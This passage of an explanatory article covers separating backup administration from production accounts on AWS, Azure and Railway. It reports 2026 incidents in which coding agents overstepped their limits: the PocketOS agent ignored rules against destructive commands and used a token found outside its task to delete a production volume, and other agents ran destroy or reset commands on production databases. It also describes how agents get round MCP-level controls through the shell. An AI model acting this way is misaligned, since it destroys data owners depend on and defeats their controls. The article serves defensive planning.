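# Isolating backup administration from production identities and cloud accounts

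## Who can delete a backup

A backup is a copy of data that an organization keeps so that it can restore the data after a loss. It protects well against accidents such as a failed disk or a bad software update, but poorly against someone with legitimate administrator rights who destroys both the live data and the copy. Isolating backup administration means arranging identities, accounts and keys to prevent this. Backup administration here means the power to delete backups, shorten how long they are kept, stop new ones, or destroy the keys and accounts they depend on. Production means the live systems and data that the backups copy.

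Much of the advice on this subject comes from efforts to counter ransomware, software that criminals use to encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2024, starts from the fact that attackers destroy backups to prevent recovery. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, create the same risk without an attacker. Developers now let agents operate cloud systems with administrators' credentials, and an agent that misinterprets its task can send the same requests an attacker would.

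### A deletion is a request

A person or program can delete a cloud backup by sending the provider a request, without physical access to the disks. The provider checks who is asking and whether that identity may perform the action. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through Identity and Access Management (IAM). According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request includes the action, the resource it concerns, the identity making the request, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. IAM refuses the request unless a policy explicitly allows the action and no other policy forbids it. The decision does not depend on whether the deletion is a good idea or how many disks hold the data.

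A small firm might keep its customer database on Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service. RDS takes automated snapshots of the database, and staff take manual ones before risky changes. The firm has one administrator role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), which covers everything in the database service. Anyone using that role to manage the database can therefore also delete the snapshots, with no further permission. AWS's *Deleting a DB snapshot for Amazon RDS* describes the deletion as a few clicks in the RDS console or one call to the RDS API.

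Several kinds of boundary could separate the firm's administrator role from its backups. One is a cloud account, which sets a boundary for billing and permissions. The nearest equivalent in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is a subscription. If the firm moved its copies to a second AWS account, AWS would let the administrator role act on them only if a policy on the role and a policy in the second account both allowed the request. Each AWS account also has a root user, the original owner login, whose requests AWS generally allows within that account. Another boundary is a tenant, which is one organization's separate directory of users and roles in a cloud service such as Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system.

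Sign-in often crosses these boundaries. An identity provider is a system that signs users in and confirms their identity to other systems. In its *Glossary*, NIST, the US standards institute, calls the statement that the provider sends about a user's sign-in an "assertion". Under federation, one system accepts sign-ins confirmed by another. Staff then need fewer passwords, but federation can also remove the protection of a second account. If the firm's production and backup accounts both trust the same identity provider, whoever controls that provider can get into both. NIST calls a set of systems "under common administrative and access control" a security domain, and two accounts can easily form one.

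### Six ways to take recovery away

A recovery point is a backup of a system at one moment. A backup service keeps recovery points in a vault, the container to which it applies its rules. An administrator can prevent recovery by deleting recovery points or by changing something they depend on.

- Deleting recovery points is the plain case. The owner can no longer return to those moments, and if every point goes, there is nothing to restore.
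- Shortening retention, the period for which the service keeps each backup, can amount to a mass deletion. AWS's *Backup retention period* gives a range of 0 to 35 days for a single RDS database, and 0 turns automated backups off. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* warns that turning them off deletes all the existing automated ones, and that after turning them on again the owner can restore only from that point onward. The same page mentions an innocent reason for doing it, the loading of large amounts of data, though AWS strongly discourages the practice.
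- Switching off soft delete removes a second chance. Soft delete keeps deleted data recoverable for a fixed period while the rest of the system treats it as gone. In Azure an owner can make the feature permanent, with a window of up to 180 days. Without that setting, as Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* explains, a single backup administrator can shorten the window at once. Soft delete also depends on somebody noticing: the NCSC points out that an attacker can simply delete everything and wait for the window to close.
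- Stopping new backups does no visible harm on the day. The old recovery points then expire on schedule with nothing to replace them. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* describes the same process after an owner deletes a database but keeps its automated backups: no new snapshots arrive, and the retained ones eventually expire completely. With seven-day retention, a firm has about a week to notice.
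- Destroying the encryption key leaves the recovery points in place and makes them unreadable. AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a customer's key, and the customer can cancel during that time. The key performs no cryptographic operations in the meantime, so a restore that needs it has to wait for the cancellation. Customers cannot delete the keys that AWS itself owns or manages.
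- Closing the account takes the vault with it. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days with its backups intact, and then deletes the contents of its vaults unless the customer has reopened it.

The NCSC also describes two attacks in which the attacker doesn't delete backups directly. The attacker can remove every login that the victim would use to reach the backups. If the service keeps a fixed number of copies and discards the oldest, the attacker can instead flood the store with corrupted backups to displace the good ones. Keeping copies for a fixed time prevents the second attack.

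Azure's Backup Contributor role lets a user stop a backup and delete its data, while the Backup Operator role allows backups and restores but not deletion. Microsoft recommends the operator role for automation. Its training material includes a tabletop exercise in which an attacker phishes a Backup Contributor's credentials at a fictional company, Contoso, and within 30 minutes weakens the protections, deletes every backup item, removes the vault and launches ransomware. Although the scenario is fictional, the role does allow an attacker to stop backups and delete their data, which is the step that matters most for recovery.

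### What a vault lock prevents

A vault lock blocks deletion before a set date. In governance mode, users with sufficient permissions can remove the lock, so it stops a careless junior employee but probably not the small firm's administrator, whose permissions are broad by design. In compliance mode, the lock becomes final after a grace time of at least three days, chosen by the owner. Until then, an authorized user can still withdraw it. Afterwards, AWS prevents everyone, including the root user, from deleting a recovery point early or changing its lifecycle, and says that its own staff cannot alter the lock either. Mistakes also become permanent, so if someone has set a recovery point to last "always", the firm will pay for its storage indefinitely.

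A compliance lock protects recovery points already in the vault, but it does not ensure that new backups arrive. It covers only recovery points in AWS Backup, so it does not protect the snapshots that the small firm makes directly in RDS. A new minimum retention period does not extend the life of recovery points that were in the vault before the lock. If the account is closed, AWS deletes its backups 90 days later, even if the vault is locked.

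AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault that is always in compliance mode and keeps its backups in an account belonging to the backup service. By default, it encrypts them with a key that AWS owns, so the customer cannot delete the key. If someone closes the customer's account, a group of approvers chosen in advance can still have the backups restored or copied elsewhere, but only until the post-closure period ends.

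### How an agent comes to hold these powers

An agent can act at a cloud provider only with a credential, which it can get in three ways.

An agent's owner may assign it a role. On a hosting platform such as AWS's Bedrock AgentCore, the agent uses an execution role that the owner sets up beforehand, and AWS notes that the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. Developers who control the agent's code can restrict it further by having it request temporary credentials with narrower permissions for each tool. In both cases, someone has set the agent's permissions, and an auditor can read them.

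Perhaps more often, an agent on a developer's machine uses the developer's own access. AWS says that without additional controls, developers often let agents use their personal administrator credentials, or even production roles. AWS also offers a sign-in flow for agents. The user logs in through a browser and approves the request, and the agent then acts on the user's behalf with the same permissions. Access tokens last up to an hour, and the agent's software can renew them without a new sign-in. AWS lists account root users among those who may approve an agent this way. The sign-in gives the agent access to a tool on the AWS MCP Server, which connects agents to AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools. AWS says this tool can carry out any of more than 15,000 operations with the user's existing credentials.

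The third way is to find a credential that nobody meant the agent to have. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how agents inherit the credentials in a developer's environment, including login keys, access tokens and saved cloud profiles. Most of these are bearer secrets, which anyone who holds them can use. The paper cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid. An agent with a command line needs no exploit to use such secrets because, as *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out, any shell command it runs can read the credentials in its environment. In 2026, an agent deleted data belonging to the company PocketOS using a token from outside its assigned task. The Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group, observes that a human developer with that token could have done the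 same damage.

Borrowed access can reach production even if nobody decided that it should. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team of three developers who had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. The same environments held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. The team lost nothing because the developers had just created the tables for temporary use, but no control would have treated a customer table differently. Turning off the prompts and keeping credentials in the environment were both ordinary conveniences, but together they let the agents destroy production data. The account is anonymized and its records are confidential, so it is weak evidence of how common the situation is.

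AWS can treat an agent's requests more strictly than a person's only when the agent works through an MCP server that AWS runs. AWS marks each of those requests, and the account owner can write a rule that refuses marked deletions. But many agents can also run shell commands and scripts. Requests sent that way go straight to the service with the developer's credential and no mark, so AWS cannot distinguish them from requests made by the developer's own scripts. AWS acknowledges that the rule does not cover this second path. Both paths fail if the underlying role lacks permission to delete. For backup purposes, it is therefore sensible to assume that an agent can do anything allowed by any credential it can reach.

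### Another place, another administrator

To judge whether a backup would survive a destructive administrator, human or otherwise, its owner has to establish which identities could destroy it, what steps they would take, and what would stop them. A role that cannot delete snapshots may still be able to edit its own permissions or reset the password of someone who can delete them. Such a chain from a credential to an operation it was never directly granted is called a privilege path, and a list of who holds the delete permission will not show it.

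The test takes a minute to apply to the small firm. The administrator role, and any agent using it, could delete each manual snapshot with one request and all the automated snapshots with one settings change. Nothing would have prevented these deletions.

Copying snapshots to a data centre in another country protects a firm against fire, flood and a regional outage. It doesn't protect the firm against its own administrator if the copies are in the same account under the same role, because that role can delete snapshots in either location. A copy managed by a different administrator could survive deletion by the first, even in the same city and with the same provider as the original, provided that no production credential can be used to reach it.

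Firms usually get that separation by using a second account, but the two accounts can easily be separate in name only. AWS (2026) announced in June that an agent using its MCP server can choose a different saved profile for each command, and so move between accounts and roles within one conversation. This is convenient for developers who work across many accounts, as AWS says, but if a developer's laptop holds both a production profile and a backup profile, an agent working there has both. The firm would do better to keep the backup credential off that machine and behind a separate sign-in, and to require a second person to approve deletions over a channel that the production administrator does not control.

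## Two agent deletions in 2026: PocketOS and DataTalks.Club

In early 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases of two small organizations that lacked that kind of separation. The backups that the owners could see disappeared at the same time. Both organizations got their data back because their hosting providers held other copies that the owners had not arranged.

### PocketOS: one token, one request

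PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database on Railway, a hosting platform, in a volume (a virtual disk attached to a service). On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before release. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. Some reports date the deletion to 25 April, the day Crane posted his account, but his post and the AI Incident Database's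 *Railway API* page both date it to the 24th.

Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains. But it was an account token, the broadest kind that Railway issues, which works on everything in the account and in every workspace the user belongs to. Five days after the deletion, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab accepted part of the blame in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to pick, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

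A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion either. Railway's *Public API* describes three kinds of token that customers can create in the dashboard, covering the whole account, one workspace, or one environment of one project. A token for staging alone could not have touched production. But the domains presumably belonged to production services, and none of the three kinds can be limited to one type of operation, such as editing domains. Crane's complaint that every Railway token is "effectively root" is about right within a token's scope, but it overstates how far that scope extends.

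The agent also had written instructions, in both Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody disputes that the rules were in place and that the agent sent the deletion request anyway.

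When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company kept the data for 48 hours so the user could undo the deletion. Abdelwahab had advertised this safeguard in an earlier post. A deletion through the API took effect at once and could not be undone. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one through the API. In *Postgres volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer, antjanlaban (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

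### Two accounts of the same backups

According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one deletion removed both. PocketOS restored from the newest copy it could use, which was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything.

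According to Abdelwahab's account, published on 29 April, Railway had recovered the database and PocketOS was running again with all its data. The agent's request had set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it, and this made the backups "look unavailable in the UI". Customers can schedule backups in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site for every customer, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the restoration, after early indications that Railway could not recover the data.

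The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Crane described what a customer could find and use, while Abdelwahab described what the company held. A backup that nobody could find was of little use to a founder with customers waiting at rental counters. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway restored from, or why finding it took days. It is also unclear whether the cascade destroyed the customer's own backups or only hid them. Crane had good grounds for assuming they were gone, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Backups* still included that warning in December 2026.

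### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

The PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had meant it to have, whereas the agent at DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses, used access that the founder, Alexey Grigorev, had knowingly given it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev published as alexeyondata in early March 2026, describes the incident in detail.

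Grigorev wanted to move a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The course platform already ran there, managed by Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages, and its destroy command deletes everything on that list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised a separate setup for the new site, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

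On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev started the deployment from a new computer and forgot that the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates one by one. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the archived Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the production resources as managed by Terraform.

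The agent then had trouble deleting the resources piecemeal and proposed the destroy command instead, reasoning that Terraform should remove what it had created. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent run the command. It removed the database, the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the machine that gave administrators access to the rest. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

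AWS had taken its nightly backup at 2 a.m. that day. Grigorev could see the event in the RDS log, but he could not open the snapshot, and the list of snapshots was empty. According to AWS support, the request was to delete everything, including the backups.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the AWS bill and had a promised response time of within an hour. Support replied in about 40 minutes. An engineer had found a snapshot on AWS's side that did not appear in Grigorev's console. After a long phone call and an internal escalation, AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion, and it appeared in the console. The table of students' answers alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

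### Copies that nobody had promised

Crane's token and Grigorev's AWS access could each delete a production database, but neither man could list or delete the copy that eventually restored it. Those copies were isolated from the production administrator, but through the provider's internal practices rather than the customer's design. Neither customer could have written such a copy into a recovery plan, because neither knew how old it would be, how long the provider would keep it, or whether staff would agree to look for it.

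Other Railway customers had less luck. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April asked for any snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure. The employee who answered offered none and did not mention disaster backups. The request was the same one the PocketOS agent sent, but the answer was very different. It is unclear whether Railway could have restored that volume.

In May a children's education business lost its production data when someone deleted the schema containing its tables from inside the database. The customer, docrocket-mad, quoted Abdelwahab's post in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same check that had saved PocketOS. The request was refused because Railway has safeguards for volume deletions, which happen in its own infrastructure, but treats a command inside the database as the customer's own valid action.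 The customer accepted the distinction and turned to decoding the database's transaction log, but added that the post had arguably implied more protection than Railway provides. In September a similar request, titled *Volume data loss*, got a similar reply from Railway's support bot.

Provider-held copies can also disappear without a deletion request. In August, santiago-restrepo (2026) returned to an idle project and found two volumes missing (*Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*). Railway had removed them after the subscription lapsed, and the plan included no backups. One volume had held the only copy of the customer's workflows.

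*Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how Google Cloud, Railway's own provider, wrongly suspended Railway's account on 19 May. The dashboard and the API ran on Google's infrastructure, so both went offline. InfoQ (2026) noted that customers could not reach their database backups during the outage. The backups may have been intact, but access to them depended on a single parent account that no Railway customer could see or influence.

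### Other deletions up to December 2026

Agents kept deleting people's data through the rest of the year. In July a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website on Supabase, a hosted database service. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. To compare versions of the database's structure, the agent used a tool that needs a scratch database and empties it before use, but it gave the tool the production database instead. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 catalogue entries. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and data held elsewhere, but had to rebuild part of the site. The backups survived the reset, but it is unknown whether the same credentials could have been used to delete them.

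In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The recovery again relied on a provider's copy, but file recovery is an ordinary Dropbox feature.

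Reports of agent deletions need checking, because an agent is now a plausible cause of any missing data. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, posted after the May outage, Railway customer siriuswitje (2026) blamed Railway's own agent for swapping in a blank disk. Support found the 433 MiB of data still on the original volume and traced the fault to corruption from the outage. It then advised taking a backup before attempting a repair, but the customer's plan did not allow backups.

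In October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the fully edited second season of a reality series made for the broadcaster TV4. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but recutting it pushed the launch into 2027.

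### Remedies against the same credential

A fair test of the changes made after each incident is whether the agent, given the same credential again, could still prevent recovery.

Railway's main change covers the route that the PocketOS agent took. *Changelog #0288* (Railway, 2026) announced that, since the end of April, deleting a volume through the API starts the same 48-hour delay as in the dashboard. Railway also delays the deletion of the volume's backups. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) describes a customer's failed attempts in August to remove a leftover volume through the API, the command-line tool and the dashboard agent, and by deleting a whole service. Railway's support bot explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window, which "cannot be shortened", even by staff. An account token can therefore still schedule a deletion, but apparently without bypassing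 the delay.

Like any soft delete, the delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Railway's bot told a user in *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026) that Railway emails the account owner a restoration link. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so the link would have been enough. But the agent deleted the data on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have ended on Sunday, before a business that closes at weekends reopened.

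Crane had asked for a stronger safeguard, a confirmation by text message or email that an agent could not complete by itself. Railway instead chose a delay, which keeps automated deployment scripts working but lets the deletion go ahead by default.

Other routes stay open to the same token:

- Wiping a volume is a different operation from deleting it. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, separated the two and offered the 48-hour grace period only for deletion.
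- Railway's API can reset database passwords. An agent with an account token could therefore probably get into the database and delete the contents from inside, where Railway's safeguards do not apply.
- Customers can delete individual backups by hand and change the backup schedule at any time. Abdelwahab describes the new delay for backups that go with their volume, and does not mention those that someone removes separately.
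- Railway has a newer feature, point-in-time recovery, which can return a database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. This helps a lot after a bad command inside the database. But when a customer switches it off, Railway deletes the storage that holds the archive.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that if someone deletes the project or the volume, "only the offsite logical dumps survive", meaning database exports that the customer makes and stores elsewhere. The guide's recipe for automating these exports creates the storage in the same Railway project and gives the storage keys to a service in that project, so an account token that can delete the database can probably delete the exports too. Storage outside Railway, which the guide mentions as an alternative, is the better choice for protection against an agent with an account token, with the credential for deleting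 exports kept out of the project.

Railway also wants agents to stop using raw tokens. Users sign in to its MCP server through a browser, and the server issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers only a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent using it cannot go rogue. That may be true of an agent that can act only through the server. But the PocketOS agent had a command line and found a token on disk, and any other agent with that access can also bypass the server. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, customers replying to sungkhum asked for keys with narrower scopes. As of early December, the three dashboard token types still differ only in how much of the account they cover.

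Grigorev made more changes than Railway did, most of them during the day he spent waiting for AWS. The incident write-up contains no mention of a second AWS account for the new copies, so the table is based on the assumption that the same administrator access reaches them.

| Change at DataTalks.Club | What it prevents | Could the same AWS access still destroy the backups? |
|---|---|---|
| Backups outside Terraform's control, with extra copies in S3, AWS's file storage | One destroy command taking the database and every backup together | Yes, with separate requests |
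| A nightly test that restores the latest backup into a new database and queries it | Discovering too late that a backup does not work | Yes, including the restored database |
| Deletion protection, in Terraform and in AWS | Accidental deletion | Yes, after switching the protection off |
| Version history on the S3 copies | Losing a file to an ordinary deletion or overwrite | Yes, by deleting the old versions too |
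| Terraform's state file in S3 instead of on a laptop | A missing or outdated state file | Yes; permissions stay the same |
| No command execution or file writes for the agent | The agent acting before anyone reads the plan | Not through the agent, while the restriction holds |

Grigorev acknowledges that deletion protection can be switched off from the command line and says its value is to "add friction". Friction would very likely have been enough in February, since the agent was tidying up and had no reason to look for backups. It is a weaker defence against an agent like the one at PocketOS, which met an obstacle and looked for a way round it. The nightly restore test does not prevent deletion, but a test that included losing the original database would have shown Grigorev months earlier what the backups depended on.

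The ban on running commands is the only change that removes the agent's access. But it depends on a setting the developer controls, and the developers in Salomon and colleagues' account had turned off a similar one. Reading plans by hand is also less reliable than it sounds. Grigorev considered the destroy command before it ran and judged it sensible because the agent's one-sentence reason was. The written plan would have listed the production database by name.

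Grigorev was also considering separate AWS accounts for development and production at AI Shipping Labs. That would keep an agent working in development away from the live site. It would not protect the backups from an agent working in production unless the backups were stored in another account that production's administrators could not access.

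## AWS: a separate backup account in the same organization

The standard warning against keeping production and backups in one cloud account is the case of Code Spaces, which hosted source code for developers. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's closing notice. On 17 June 2014, an intruder with access to its AWS control panel demanded a large fee to stop an attack that was flooding its servers with traffic. Code Spaces changed its passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and began deleting resources on seeing the attempt. Within about 12 hours, the company lost every disk snapshot, storage bucket and machine image, along with some live disks and servers. The intruder made these deletions from the control panel without ever logging in to a server, and Code Spaces stopped trading as a result.

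The notice lists offsite backups among the losses. Network Computing's *Code Spaces* argued that copies in several AWS regions were not offsite while one console controlled them all. It suggested allowing only a separate account to delete backups and keeping that account's key fob in the office safe. An AI agent could not reach the fob there either. geek.co.il's *Code Spaces break-in lessons* (2014) went further and treated the hosting provider itself as the single point of failure.

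### Copying a recovery point to a backup account

AWS lets a customer group its accounts into an organization. One of them, the management account, sits above the rest, which AWS calls member accounts. Suppose the small firm with the customer database now has a production account and a backup account, both members of one organization. AWS describes how a copy gets from one to the other:

1. Someone signed in to the management account switches on cross-account backup. No other account can switch it on or off.
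2. An administrator in the backup account creates a vault and chooses an encryption key for it. The account's default vault will not work, because other accounts cannot share its key.
3. The same administrator attaches a policy to the vault that allows production to copy recovery points into it. AWS rejects every other cross-account action.
4. If production encrypts its data with a customer-managed key, the firm shares that key with the backup account.
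5. An administrator in production adds a copy rule to the backup plan, which is the schedule that AWS Backup follows. The rule names the destination vault and sets the date on which the copy expires.
6. AWS Backup creates the recovery point in production, copies it across and re-encrypts it with the destination vault's key. The first copy is complete, and later ones usually contain only the changes.

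Because the copy is re-encrypted, it stays readable even if someone destroys production's key. AWS Backup does not restore directly from one account into another, so the firm recovers by copying the recovery point back to production and restoring it there.

If an agent with full administrator rights in production cannot sign in to the backup account, it can add recovery points to that account's vault but cannot delete any. This is a large improvement on the firm's original setup, where one request deleted a snapshot. But the agent can still stop new copies by removing the copy rule, or set them to expire after a day. If the vault has a lock with a minimum retention period, AWS refuses copies that would expire sooner. The firm can set an alert for the failed copy job, whereas a short-lived copy would look normal.

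### What the management account can do to the backup account

When someone creates a member account from within the organization, AWS automatically adds a role called OrganizationAccountAccessRole. The role has full administrative permissions in the new account and accepts users and roles from the management account, so an administrator in the management account can become an administrator in the backup account in one step. An existing account that joins by invitation does not have the role unless someone creates it. The firm can delete the role, but an administrator in the management account could still get in by assigning a user to the backup account through AWS's shared sign-in service.

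This matters most to small firms because the account that creates an organization becomes its management account, and AWS does not let the customer change which account that is later. If the firm creates the organization from its existing production account, its database administrator role may gain power over the new backup account, and the separation would then achieve very little. The firm should instead create the organization from a new account that runs nothing else, then invite the production account to join.

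The management account also controls organization-wide backup policies. AWS describes using one to create a backup plan in the production account, where administrators can see the plan but not edit it. This removes the simplest way for a production agent to stop backups or shorten retention, but other ways remain. In an example policy on AWS re:Post, AWS's community site, the plan selects resources by a tag and runs under a role in each member account. An agent tidying up tags or unused roles in production could therefore stop the backups without changing the policy. An agent in the management account can change the policy itself, which affects every account it covers.

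A delegated administrator is a member account that the management account has authorized to run a service for the whole organization. For AWS Backup, this can include writing backup policies and monitoring jobs in other accounts. Delegation keeps routine work out of the management account, but if the firm delegated backup policies to a production account for convenience, an agent there could change how AWS backs up every other account.

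Closing the backup account is the most damaging of these powers. According to AWS's *Close an account created in Account Factory*, someone in the management account can close member accounts without signing in to each one as root. AWS's *CloseAccount* limits closures in any 30 days to 250 accounts or 20% of the organization's accounts, whichever is higher, up to 1,000. This limit does not protect a firm with two or three accounts. An agent can close a member account with one API request, but closing the management account, or an account outside any organization, requires the console.

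The firm would lose access to its backups as soon as the closure took effect, and the 90-day countdown to their deletion would begin. To reopen the account, the customer must contact AWS support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. AWS sends the closure notice to the root user's email address. If that address uses a domain registered through AWS in the same account, AWS suspends the domain some days after the closure and the email stops working. AWS warns that the customer is then locked out, because recovering the account requires email and recovering the domain requires the account.

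Removing the backup account from the organization does less harm. The account keeps its existing backups, but new copies from production stop because AWS Backup copies only between accounts in the same organization. An agent would also be less likely to do this by accident, because AWS requires some preparation, such as a valid payment method for the account.

### Service control policies

A service control policy (SCP) limits the permissions that users and roles in a member account can have, but doesn't grant any. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, if an SCP forbids deleting recovery points, nobody in the affected account can delete them, not even the root user or an administrator whose own permissions allow everything. SCPs also apply to delegated administrators.

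For the firm's backup account, a useful SCP would forbid deleting recovery points, changing the vault's access policy, and disabling or deleting encryption keys. AWS also recommends an SCP that stops the account from leaving the organization and taking the backups with it. In production, an SCP could stop an agent from removing the tag or role that backups depend on.

None of this restricts the management account. AWS states that SCPs "don't affect users or roles in the management account". Someone who enters the backup account through OrganizationAccountAccessRole is using a role in that account, so the SCP does apply and the deletion would fail. But the same person can return to the management account, detach the policy and try again. They can also disable SCPs for the whole organization, which detaches all of them, and re-enabling the feature does not reattach them. No SCP can prevent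 them from closing the backup account either, because they do so from the management account.

An agent trying to clean up the backup account might well stop after the refusal, but one like the PocketOS agent might keep trying. If it had rights in the management account, it would not need to look for another credential.

AWS is testing a different arrangement with a limited number of customers, in which AWS manages the policies itself. One of these policies stops people working in a project from closing its account. The customer's own administrators cannot change or remove that policy, but the customer must rely on AWS to manage it.

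### A locked vault under a hostile parent

Unlike an SCP, a finalized vault lock in compliance mode restricts even an administrator who comes in from the management account. That administrator could still close the account or attack the encryption key.

For types of data that AWS Backup does not fully manage, including the firm's RDS database, AWS requires the destination vault to use a customer-managed encryption key. If that key is in the backup account, anyone with administrator rights there can schedule its deletion, and the vault lock does not prevent this. A firm that uses a standard vault for its database copies therefore needs a key-deletion alert that reaches someone outside the affected accounts.

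AWS mentions a milder problem with virtual machine backups. If someone disables the machine image a backup depends on, the backup can't be restored, even from a locked vault, until someone enables the image again. No data is lost, but during an emergency staff would have to work out why the restore was failing.

### Logically air-gapped vaults

AWS introduced the logically air-gapped vault in August 2024 to remove several of these weaknesses. The vault relies only on permissions and account boundaries for separation, rather than the physical disconnection from the network that "air gap" traditionally meant.

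The vault is in compliance mode from creation. In AWS's example, the lock date and creation date are identical to the millisecond, so an administrator has no grace period in which to withdraw the lock. The owner must set a minimum retention period of at least seven days, and AWS refuses any backup that would expire sooner. The backups are stored in the service's own account and encrypted by default with an AWS-owned key, so an agent in production or in the management account cannot delete a recovery point early or make it unreadable.

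Seven days is short if an agent has stopped new backups. A month or more would cost more in storage but give staff a realistic chance to notice.

The owner can share the vault with specific accounts, including accounts in other organizations, but not with a whole organization. Those accounts can view and restore the backups. A firm can therefore prepare a clean recovery account in advance and start restoring there while it is still investigating what went wrong in production.

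Until late 2025, customers had to create a backup in a standard vault, copy it to the air-gapped one and pay for both copies. AWS (2025) announced on 17 November that customers could use the air-gapped vault as the primary backup target. Some services, including S3, back up directly to it. For others, such as Amazon Aurora databases and virtual disks, AWS Backup first creates a temporary recovery point in a standard vault, copies it and then deletes it. According to AWS's *Primary backups to logically air-gapped vaults*, someone can manually delete the temporary recovery point while the copy is still running. AWS suggests locking the standard vault too if this is a concern.

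An air-gapped vault cannot accept a backup of an RDS database encrypted with the key that AWS manages for RDS. AWS Backup stores the backup only in the standard vault and reports the job as successful, with a message that explains where the backup went. If the small firm checked only the job's status, it could believe for months that it had air-gapped backups when it had none. The reliable check is to list the recovery points in the air-gapped vault.

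Ordinary security work can also interrupt the copies. When AWS Backup copies a machine image, it briefly shares the image with an account belonging to the service. Some companies run automated tools that revoke sharing with outside accounts, and AWS warns that such a tool will make the copy fail. An agent told to remove external access from production could also make the copy fail by following its instructions correctly.

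### Does the vault replace the backup account?

For direct backups, the air-gapped vault has to be in the same account and region as production, which seems to contradict the advice to use a separate account. AWS argues in *Streamline ransomware protection while reducing cost with logically air-gapped vault primary backup* that it does not, because the data is already in an account that the customer does not control, so customers no longer need what AWS calls a data bunker account. AWS also gives a practical reason: a central vault that receives copies from many accounts can handle only 30 cross-region copy jobs, and customers cannot raise that limit.

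AWS is right that a production administrator cannot delete recovery points from the vault, whichever of the customer's accounts owns it. But the argument is weaker when someone loses or closes the owning account. If the production account owns the vault, closing that account cuts the firm off from both its live data and its backups, and both are gone after 90 days. The backups remain accessible if the backup account owns the vault instead. AWS acknowledges that a takeover of the backup account or the management account can make intact backups inaccessible, and it offers approval teams for that case.

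For a firm worried mainly about an agent making a mistake in production, an air-gapped vault in the production account is probably good enough, and much simpler than a second account. The agent would have to close the whole account to endanger the backups, and the firm would notice that immediately. A firm that also wants protection against a determined intruder has reason to keep another copy in the backup account.

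### What a customer-managed key puts back within reach

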